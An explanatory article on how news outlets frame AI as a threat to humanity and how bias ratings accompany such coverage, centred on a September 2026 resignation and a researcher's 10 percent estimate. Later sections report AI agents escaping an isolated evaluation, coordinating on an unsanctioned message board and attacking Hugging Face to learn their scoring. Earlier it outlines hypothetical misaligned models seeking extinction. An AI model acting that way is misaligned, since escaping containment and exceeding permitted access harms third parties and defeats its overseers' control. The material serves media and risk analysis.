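# News coverage of AI as a threat to humanity, and the political bias ratings attached to it

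## What it means to frame AI as a threat to humanity, and what a bias rating is

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to humanity presents the survival or long-term future of the human species as depending on what AI systems do, or on what people do with them. General news outlets have published such coverage since at least 2014. In roughly the same period, a few companies began to assign political labels to news outlets. News aggregators, which collect other outlets' articles and group those about the same event, began to show these labels beside articles, so many readers now see warnings about AI and political labels on the same screen.

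Suppose a reader opens Ground News, one of these aggregators, and sees the headline "AI could wipe out humanity, researchers warn" (invented for this example) beside a blue, white and red bar with percentages for left, centre and right. From the headline, the reader learns that some researchers have made a claim about an outcome. The reader has to open the articles to find out how likely the researchers think it is, what evidence they have, and whether "wipe out" was their own phrase. The bar shows how the rated outlets that covered the event divide among the three categories, according to a label that somebody gave each publication as a whole. A mostly blue bar does not mean that the researchers are on the left or wrong, or that the articles treat AI in a left-wing way, since the raters judged the outlets and not these articles.

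### Framing and agenda setting

The standard account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), which defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though many frames do only some of this. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. What a frame leaves out matters as much, because readers seldom supply a cause or a remedy that a text never mentions.

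The extinction frame presents the end of humanity as the main thing at stake in AI. In Entman's scheme, the problem is that everyone might die, the cause is that companies are racing to build systems they cannot control, the judgement is that this is reckless, and the remedy is for governments to make them stop. A report can mention extinction in passing without using this frame.

Some framing experiments change only the wording. In one that Entman describes, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When told that the certain programme would "save" 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When told that 400 would die under the same programme, 22 percent did. Scholars call this an equivalency frame, because the two descriptions are logically the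 same. De Vreese and Lecheler explain in *Framing Theory* (2016) that journalists mostly use emphasis frames instead, which bring forward different considerations, each of them possibly relevant. Readers of two emphasis frames have received different information, so if they disagree, the wording need not be the reason.

Coverage of a single essay illustrates emphasis frames. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the risks of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) emphasized the risk of "civilization-level damage" unless people intervened quickly. Quartz described a "civilizational-risk map" and focused on the awkwardness of such a warning from a company in the AI race. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the remedies more newsworthy than the dangers. Those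 remedies included progressive taxation and the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Kahn also read the essay as partly a marketing message, though not an insincere one. David Sacks, an adviser to the US president on AI, treats such warnings themselves as the problem. According to the journalist Amrith Ramkumar, in an interview that TPT carried in September 2026, Sacks calls them regulatory capture, an attempt by a company to bend the rules in its own favour.

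Agenda setting is the influence of the news media on which issues the public considers important. The political scientist James Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, observed that scholars have never settled on one definition of framing, but he did offer a way to keep it apart from agenda setting, which *Notes on frames and framing effects* (2021) quotes. A framing effect comes from how a text describes an issue. An agenda-setting effect comes from how much emphasis the issue gets at all. (The word "emphasis" is unhelpful here: an emphasis frame stresses one part of an issue, while agenda setting concerns the whole issue's place among others.)

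Coverage of AI after 2023 is a plausible example. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes a time when everyone in AI seemed to want to discuss only existential risk, and a later period when people used AI for work and school and stopped discussing it. This is an impression, not a count of articles. But if it is right, a newspaper reader could have come to rank the danger lower without reading an argument against it.

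### Five claims that headlines run together

"Threat to humanity" covers several claims, most of which differ in how many people survive and whether the survivors could ever recover. The headlines in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker asserts | Sample headline |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans are left | "AI could kill every person on Earth, scientist says" |
| Existential risk | Humans die out, or live on with their future permanently and drastically damaged | "AI may take control for good, researchers warn" |
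| Catastrophe | Harm on an enormous scale, perhaps millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover | "AI-designed virus could kill millions" |
| Civilisational disruption | Economies, governments or ways of life break down or change radically, with or without deaths | "AI could upend work and government in ten years" |
| Species-level wording | No particular outcome; humanity as a whole is at stake | "AI will test humanity, chief executive says" |

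Every extinction claim is also a claim of existential risk, but not every claim of existential risk is about extinction. A reporter who changes "existential threat" to "extinction" therefore narrows the speaker's meaning to its worst case. Some speakers do explicitly mean extinction. Jon Bateman, introducing the AI critic Nate Soares on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, said that in Soares's view AI has put humanity on a path to "literal extinction". Other phrases are harder to classify. In the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which the South African outlet Daily Maverick reprinted as *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), the danger was "loss of control of our civilization". This would be an existential risk if the loss were permanent, but a very serious disruption if people could regain control.

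Species-level wording differs in kind from the rest of the table because a writer can attach it to any outcome or to none. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI will "test who we are as a species" and that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Neither phrase predicts that anyone will die. Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, and writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

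Amodei does, however, describe several ways in which a powerful model might set out to exterminate humanity. It might conclude from its reading on ethics that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or take the world for a video game in which the goal is to defeat all other players. Amodei does not think such misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its makers never intended) is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but does consider it a real risk. The essay also describes a catastrophe, a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", and a disruption, the upheaval of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A headline writer could therefore pick any row of the table and quote Amodei correctly, but the headline "Anthropic chief predicts human extinction" would still be false.

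### How the extinction claim reached general news

The argument that AI threatens humanity is older than the news coverage of it. In the usual version, a system trained to achieve many different goals learns that power helps with all of them. Amodei traces this version back at least twenty years, and for much of that time it circulated among philosophers and on internet forums. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the difficulty of controlling machines far more intelligent than people, which found readers in the technology industry. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion essay hostile to the argument, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that the book strongly influenced the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Habryka was describing a success of his own community, which is a reason to discount his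 remark somewhat.

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about new software for the system he used to speak, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The same article quoted Musk's phrase "our biggest existential threat" and a dissenter, the chatbot creator Rollo Carpenter, who expected people to remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". A famous scientist's warning and a calmer view from someone else in the field were enough for a news story, without any new research.

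The experts' own first public letter was much milder. More than seventy AI scientists and safety researchers, including Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, signed it in January 2015, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Its opening refers to reaping AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Jesse Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) listed thirteen outlets that had covered it, including the BBC, CNBC and The Telegraph, so even a carefully worded letter could get attention if its signatories were famous enough.

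OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI gained a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* pointed out that society had paused other technologies "with potentially catastrophic effects on society" and could do so again. The letter still described the threat in terms of catastrophe and loss of control. The language shifted to extinction on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with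 Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) points out that the signatories did not explain what the dangers were, how severe they might be, how to reduce them or who should do it. In Entman's terms, they defined a problem without giving its cause or remedy, which presumably made it easier for people who disagreed about both to sign. The backers wanted attention. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement published the same day, they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. This was an attempt at agenda setting, and the news media took up the subject for a while. In June 2023 TIME magazine put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. The subject then faded, but by September 2026 it was back in the news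 enough that the radio programme On the Media devoted an episode to the argument, WNYC Studios' *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*.

### Bias, reliability and sensationalism

A reader who calls a story about AI and extinction biased may mean that it favours one political side, that its facts are wrong, or that its language is more alarming than its content. A report can have any one of these faults without the others, as some coverage of the one-sentence statement does.

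Three headlines about the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk differ in tone and accuracy, but none leans left or right. Dan Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023) has about as sensational a headline as the material allowed, but it quotes the statement word for word. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* has a cooler headline that is slightly inaccurate, because the signatories listed AI alongside nuclear war as a priority without calling the two dangers equal. The error may not have started with Engadget, since the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes "on Scale with Nuclear War".

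Sober articles can also overstate a prediction. Axios quoted a passage in which Amodei expected AI to "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Kahn, in a measured and mostly sceptical article, reported a prediction that those jobs "will be eliminated", which is a stronger claim.

Entman argued that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still give readers one dominant frame, because a few opposing facts scattered through a text do not amount to a second interpretation. An article on human extinction from AI may be accurate, calm and politically neutral and still leave readers thinking that extinction is the only thing about AI worth discussing.

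The ratings that readers see mostly concern political bias. An outlet rating gives a whole publication one political label, which then applies to every article it publishes. An article-level rating, which readers see less often, labels a single text. The chief rating organisations are AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check, and CJR's *The Business of Balance* (2025) reports that Ground News draws on all three. Ground News groups articles that it treats as reports of the same event, and its coloured "bias distribution" bar shows what shares of the rated outlets in each group are left, centre and right. It also gives each outlet a separate factuality rating, but puts it behind a paywall, so most visitors see only the political ratings. CJR objects that comparing a report with other coverage doesn't measure how accurate it is. The raters acknowledge that they have political leanings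 of their own. When a CJR reporter sat in on a meeting at AllSides, the staff volunteered theirs before discussing the news. The editor in chief, Henry Brechter, went first, saying, "I'm from Boston and I have a center bias."

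## How a warning about AI becomes a news story about extinction

In September 2026, a claim that AI might kill everyone went from a post on X to the American evening news in one week. The people who made the claim had given a time span, a degree of confidence and some reasons. Reporters included only part of this, and at least one national newscast seems to have credited the claim to the wrong man.

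### The events of 7 to 15 September

The first warning of that week came from outside the AI industry. On Monday 7 September Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the UN's Human Rights Council that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Türk wanted governments to agree on "red lines", limits that no developer may cross. In Entman's terms the speech had a cause and a remedy, but most headline writers used neither. BNN Bloomberg's *AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026) were the same story by the news agency AFP. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) and CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights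 chief warns* (2026) had almost the same headline. Stanciuc's headline included both the red lines and the risk. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), from a site that specialises in international organisations, left the risk out of the headline.

The popular headline was not wrong, since it kept the word "could" and named the speaker's office. But "existential" can mean several things, and Türk did not always use it in the same sense. In an open letter on 14 September, Türk wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). That sounds more like a warning about people's quality of life than about their survival. The letter also dealt with harms that AI already causes. AFP's story about it, The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to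 rein in AI* (2026), had "unprecedented risks" in the headline instead.

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (AI that improves itself and is far more capable than people) and of "gambling with our lives". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) reports sceptics' finding that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. paddo thinks this was an ordinary press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time.

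Coxon's most widely repeated claim was that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that it could do so by the end of the decade. He gave no probability and was reporting what other people believe, though he clearly shares their fear, since he added that no other human activity is as dangerous.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X within hours. Alignment science is the work of making AI systems act on human goals and values. Maxwell (2026) reproduced his reply in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Hubinger first agreed with Coxon, writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly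 on track to get one. According to Maxwell, Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that could improve themselves.

The story then moved from researchers to politicians and chief executives. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by 10 September Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the two men's texts and found that they agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Coxon thought it might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

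Television mostly lost that distinction. WFMD's *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a Fox News column republished by a Maryland radio station, is the best record of the broadcasts, though it is hostile to them. According to the column, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* on 14 September with the words "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers wanted a slowdown because "humanity itself is at risk". On 15 September David Muir began ABC's *World News Tonight* with President Trump's response. Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a high-IQ president and called "it" a "hoax". It is hard to tell from Muir's sentence whether "it" meant the estimate, the danger in general, or the executives' call to slow down, and a person can reject any one of these and accept the others. The column interpreted "it" as the fear of extinction.

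### What the headlines kept and what they lost

Hubinger's estimate is short enough to fit almost whole into a headline, so it is a good test of what editors cut. Tom's Hardware kept nearly all of it in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The full headline gives the figure, the ten-year period and the speaker's job, then separately reports Coxon's accusation and attributes it to a departing employee.

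*Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), a Fox Business article, had the same elements in its visible headline. The page's other title, used for browser tabs and search engines, was "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent", which leaves out the decade. "Admits" is also a loaded verb, because people admit to facts, usually ones they have been hiding, and Hubinger was giving a personal guess.

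CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, also left out the ten-year period. A probability without a period has no definite meaning, and readers could take this one to mean "this year" or "eventually", which are very different risks. If the danger were spread evenly (Hubinger probably doesn't think it is), 10 percent in ten years would be about 1 percent a year, and the same yearly risk would add up to about 65 percent over a century.

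The phrase "chance AI could kill" is also odd. Read literally, it gives the odds that AI will be *able* to kill everyone, which is less alarming than the odds that it will do so. Hubinger's post is imprecise too, because the "it" in "I personally think it is >10%" follows a sentence about what AI could do. Most outlets took the figure as the chance that AI will kill everyone, which is surely what he meant.

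Maxwell's headline in SFist, a San Francisco news site, changed "more than 10%" to "10%", turning a minimum into a best guess. The sentence beneath it included Hubinger's view that current risks are low, which hardly anyone else mentioned near the top. But it also said that the 10 percent applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in the post. An overall estimate already allows for the chance that someone invents proper safeguards in time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Hubinger put that chance at one half and expected the safeguards to work perfectly. An overall risk of 10 percent would then mean a 20 percent risk without them. So although Maxwell's condition seems to soften the estimate, it understates the risk without safeguards.

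Other outlets changed the speaker. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) dropped the number and turned one researcher into several. There is some excuse for the plural, since Hubinger wrote "we" and two colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account in public. There is less excuse for Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. That headline takes the number from Hubinger and the deadline from Coxon and gives both to Coxon. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. Squeezing the same probability into four years makes a far more frightening claim, and neither man had made it. The bullet points under the headline attribute everything correctly, so the writer knew. (The slip is easy to make. paddo quotes Hubinger's post accurately, and still has "this decade" in the article's summary.)

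Some changes made the story less frightening. The Associated Press report that appeared as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) turned "the people building AI" into "some working on AI development", and "kill us all" into "threaten human life", so its readers would not know that Coxon was talking about everybody. The full headline also attributes Coxon's alarm to what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", although the three years covered both companies, according to the article itself.

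Almost all the headlines left out Coxon's reasoning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. Their researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he did not think private companies should make such a decision alone. That reasoning is easier for a reader to argue with than "AI could kill us all", and the person most likely to dispute the latter will start by questioning the speaker's character.

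### Whose 10 percent?

Muir's introduction on 15 September, as quoted in the Fox News column, included a "warning from a former AI researcher" of a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" in a decade. The columnist attacked the networks for scaremongering but did not question the attribution.

The wording suggests that the source was Hubinger, whose post contains "10%", "kill all humans" and "decade". Coxon wrote "kill us all" and "by the end of the decade", and no quoted post of his contains a percentage. CBS News credited the figure to a "top Anthropic researcher" and described the colleague who resigned as a different person. Fox Business, Tom's Hardware and SFist also distinguished between the two. No one reported that Hubinger had left in the meantime, and on 13 September, two days before the broadcast, paddo counted him among the people still employed at the companies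 Coxon had accused.

The description "former AI researcher" fits Coxon. Unless Coxon repeated the number in an interview, or the column misquotes Muir, ABC combined Muir's estimate with Coxon's job description.

The mistake would have hidden the most newsworthy part from viewers, which was that Hubinger runs the research Anthropic relies on to prevent the outcome and was describing the state of that research while working there. A former employee may have a grudge or out-of-date information. Stanciuc saw the difference on the first morning and wrote that it was neither a leak nor "a disgruntled exit". Viewers who suspect the companies of advertising would also want to know that the number came from a current employee.

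### Why newsrooms produce these versions

Most of this happens because it makes a story easier to write and defend, and none of it requires a dishonest or partisan reporter.

Reporters prefer sources from inside an organisation, and this story relied almost entirely on that connection. Most headlines about the estimate identify the speaker by his employer. Descriptions of Hubinger's rank varied, from "researcher" in Tom's Hardware to "senior official" in Fox Business and "serving executive" in Stanciuc. Coxon's time at Anthropic was short. paddo gives it as four months in one line, but in the next says he joined in July 2026, which would make it ten weeks at most. paddo also mentions critics who say six weeks. Most of his three years were therefore at OpenAI, but the headlines did not call him a "former OpenAI researcher".

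Confirmation from insiders may also explain why this warning spread when earlier ones had not. Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares it with Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which had about 1 million. Both had given similar warnings. paddo attributes the difference to senior people still at the companies, who confirmed the story this time. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, attributes it to an audience that was finally frightened enough to believe an old message. Both explanations could be true, and view counts can't show which mattered more. Hubinger replied within hours, so Coxon's post did not circulate unconfirmed for long, and the public had already been reading about misbehaving AI systems all summer.

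A number helps a story because it is short, seems precise and looks the same in every outlet, but it can also make different things seem comparable. Lichtenberg writes that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he put the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe" at 10 to 20 percent. This estimate is hard to compare with Hubinger's because a catastrophe need not kill everyone and Lichtenberg gives no period for Hinton's figure. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't show how much the two men disagree.

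Reporters also like a dispute between named people. The story began as Coxon against his employers and ended, on ABC, as Trump against the AI companies. This suits television, but it hid how little the people at the companies disagreed with Coxon, which was unusual. Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and his former chief executive mostly agreed with him. The main disagreement was over whether the remedy should be a ban or a slower pace, which takes longer to explain than a quarrel.

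Some of the coverage is wire copy, text that news agencies sell to many outlets at once. BNN Bloomberg and The New Indian Express had the same headline about Türk because they had bought the same AFP story. Fortune's long report on Coxon came from the Associated Press, Global Issues' report on Türk's letter came from the UN's news service, and a radio station in Maryland ran a column from Fox News. Someone who sees one headline in five places may think five newsrooms looked into the story, but sometimes only one did, and sometimes the source wrote the story itself.

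The last cause, and the hardest to fix, is that nobody can check whether the forecast is right. A reporter can confirm within a minute that Hubinger wrote ">10%", but if everyone is alive in September 2036, he will not have been shown wrong, because he thought survival was more likely all along. People usually judge a forecaster by collecting many forecasts and seeing whether the things he gave a 10 percent chance happened about a tenth of the time. Nobody can build up such a record for human extinction, so the newsroom checks only that he gave the number. "Researcher says 10 percent" is true whatever the real risk is, and an editor can publish it without taking any view of the risk. paddo calls the number a belief and not a measurement, and Stanciuc also pointed out that it was a personal estimate, but both put this in the body of their articles, well below the number.

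### The warning as a sales pitch

Critics began to attack the coverage within days, for different reasons. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction advertises the product, because "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". AI is extremely expensive to build, its business model is still speculative, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are considering stock market listings on the scale of a trillion dollars. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, reasons that such valuations make sense only if the companies are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology that might end the species. On this view, each warning about AI also promotes it, "intentional or not".

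Coxon anticipated the charge of marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt", he wrote, adding that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and "express fear privately". His denial is weak evidence by itself, but his account of private fear does count against the charge. If executives were using fear as marketing, they ought to sound more frightened in public than in private, and Coxon reports the reverse. He also announced that he was leaving the industry and, according to paddo, left Anthropic before any of his shares in it had vested.

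But Serazio's argument doesn't depend on Coxon lying, because it concerns the effect of warnings, whatever the speaker intended. Serazio grants that the risks can be real, and his argument leaves open whether the estimate is true. It does depend on warnings making investors or customers value AI more highly, and there is little evidence of that here. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes like efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so companies seem to sell convenience when they pay for the airtime. Natasha Lennard, a critic on Serazio's side of the question, says AI shares fell during the days of the September warnings, though share prices fall for many reasons and a few days prove little. "We do not yet have a plan" is also a strange thing to tell a customer. The theory is more plausible for investors, who may care more about the size of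 the prize than about the risk to everyone else, but nobody in this exchange has shown that it is true of them.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. This is doubtful as history, because the argument is older than the companies, and Türk, who spoke before Coxon, works for the United Nations. It describes the second week of September more accurately, because the famous number, the resignation and the call to slow down all came from people who were building AI or had just stopped.

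### The charge of distraction

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that are already known, among them AI in war, surveillance and the effects of data centres. She declines to guess what the chief executives believe, but finds it suspicious that they spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. In her account, the companies benefit when fear of the end of the world draws public attention away from local concerns such as a nearby power station.

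Few people on the other side would dispute that the present harms are real. The displacement argument is weaker where it assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. It may, but alarm about one danger may also make people more suspicious of the whole industry. Experiments on readers could test this. Türk's letter, published on the same day as Lennard's essay, covered both present harms and existential risks, so discussing one need not exclude the other.

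The timing has a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced during the summer that their models had broken out of test environments. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Coxon's resignation then put the subject on front pages, and chief executives had to respond. The timing is therefore poor evidence of convenience, though it doesn't rule it out.

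Still, the coverage is better evidence for Lennard's argument than what she uses. In his speech, Türk also complained about a handful of men with almost unlimited power, which is a present harm of the kind she writes about. Most headline writers cut that complaint and kept the existential risk. Nobody in the AI industry had to arrange this. Editors can displace a present harm just by choosing between two parts of a speech, and this would happen even if every executive were sincere.

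### Credulous reporters and readers without help

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, technology writer Karl Bode (2026) blames the journalists. He says that Coxon and the others offered "zero evidence" and that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He also argues that the story serves companies that want credit for powerful software and laws that protect them from competitors. He says reporters asked none of the obvious questions, and he would have liked them to ask, among other things, whom Coxon voted for.

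The last point can be dropped, because Coxon's vote isn't evidence about AI. His short stay at Anthropic does make him a weaker witness to that company, and outlets that printed "three years" without explanation deserve the criticism. But the short stay doesn't weaken his account of what he saw at OpenAI, and it has no bearing on Hubinger.

The charge about evidence is partly right. Neither Coxon's quoted posts nor Hubinger's reply gives an argument from known facts to 10 percent, and few of the reports supplied one. But Bode describes the claim as being that software has "gone sentient" and is thinking about killing everyone. Neither man wrote that, so reporters had no reason to ask Coxon for evidence of it. Both men were talking about whether anyone will be able to control systems that do not exist yet, and consciousness was not part of their claim.

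There was also a well-documented event behind the worry, though Bode mentions the "agentic AI hacks" only in passing. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Maxwell reports that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the Hugging Face case and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

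In the Hugging Face incident in July, large numbers of agents did something harmful to a real company that nobody had asked them to do. This is good evidence of that kind of harm, and it lends some support to Coxon's fear that developers cannot reliably contain what they build. It falls far short of showing that AI will cause extinction. The agents were seeking information about their test scores, and the rest of the argument depends on what goals and abilities much more capable systems would have. A sceptic can accept every fact about the incident and still think the 10 percent estimate is far too high. On *Today*, Guthrie moved straight to "apocalyptic outcomes" after her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic, described the incident. Bode's complaint would have been fairer if he had directed it at that leap.

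Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complains in the Irish Times that the coverage leaves its readers "uncomfortably short on answers". No reporter can find out the probability of human extinction, but other answers were available within a day. Stanciuc reported what Coxon had argued, Maxwell reported that Hubinger thought the current risk was low, and the Associated Press mentioned the suspicion of marketing and Coxon's denial in the same paragraph. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected in the headline that Coxon had failed to explain what "we" should do about it, although Coxon's sixth post had suggested a temporary ban. An individual reader cannot impose a ban, but it was a definite proposal, and a reader who knew of it could have asked a senator about it.

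## How common the extinction frame is in AI news

On 24 September 2026 Bode complained that the press had spent weeks on "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". Researchers who count AI coverage have mostly found less doomsday talk than Bode describes. In one large count that treats existential risk as a separate category, the theme appears in about 7 percent of the articles that report a harm from AI, or roughly 3 percent of all the AI articles in the sample. But that sample ends in October 2024, and a brief search found no count that includes September 2026. Bode and the researchers could both be right, since they are describing different periods and different quantities.

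### How researchers count a frame

A study's choice of outlets and search terms affects how common a frame appears to be in AI news. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, searched eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They left out the abbreviation "AI" because it produced too many false hits, such as authors' initials, so they may have missed articles that never spell out the term. Of the 2,594 articles they found, 1,588 had a storyline about AI, and the rest only mentioned it, for example in an event listing. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, were stricter and kept only articles that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. A looser search brings in more passing mentions,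 which lowers the share of any particular theme.

The articles can then be coded by hand, with people reading each one and applying written definitions to classify its content. Zai and colleagues trained eleven coders to recognise six frames, one of which, "boon and bane", covers both AI as humanity's salvation and AI as its doom. The coders' agreement on frames was 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human readers can follow context and irony, but they are slow, so samples are usually small. Vicsek and colleagues had 208 articles. A theme present in 3 percent of coverage would appear in about six of them, too few for detailed comparisons.

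A dictionary count selects articles only by the words they contain. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, selected Wall Street Journal articles that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 forms of words like "risk", "threat", "fear" and "crisis". This method is fast and anyone can repeat it, but the AI term and the risk word may be unrelated. An article could mention a bank's new chatbot in one paragraph and the risk of a recession in another. Shen reviewed a sample of 360 articles and found some like this.

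Topic models group words that tend to occur together, and a researcher interprets the groups. A rare theme may not get its own group. When Shen matched the model's 18 topics to seven domains of AI risk, system safety, the domain where extinction would normally belong, received a weight of zero. The zero comes from the sorting and doesn't mean that articles about extinction are absent, since the collection includes one headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction".

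Finer models have a different problem because their topics can mix extinction with other subjects. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) models 371,312 newspaper articles and labels one topic "X-risk Campaigns" (x-risk is short for existential risk). The topic's closest terms include "doomsday", but also "autonomous weapons" and "originally appeared". The last phrase is probably left over from notices about where an article first ran. Counting this topic as extinction coverage would also include articles about autonomous weapons.

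In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) used software that labels semantic frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word calls up, which is much smaller than a frame in Entman's sense. The word "warning", for example, implies a speaker and a topic. The software found 420,155 semantic frames in 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers picked out the kinds related to danger. They looked only at sentences that name AI, so "It could kill us all" would not count even if the sentence before it named AI.

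Large language models can analyze thousands of articles in full. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list every negative impact in each article and assign each impact to a category. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, used a similar procedure with different categories to study six countries. Because the model makes mistakes, the researchers compared a sample of its labels with their own.

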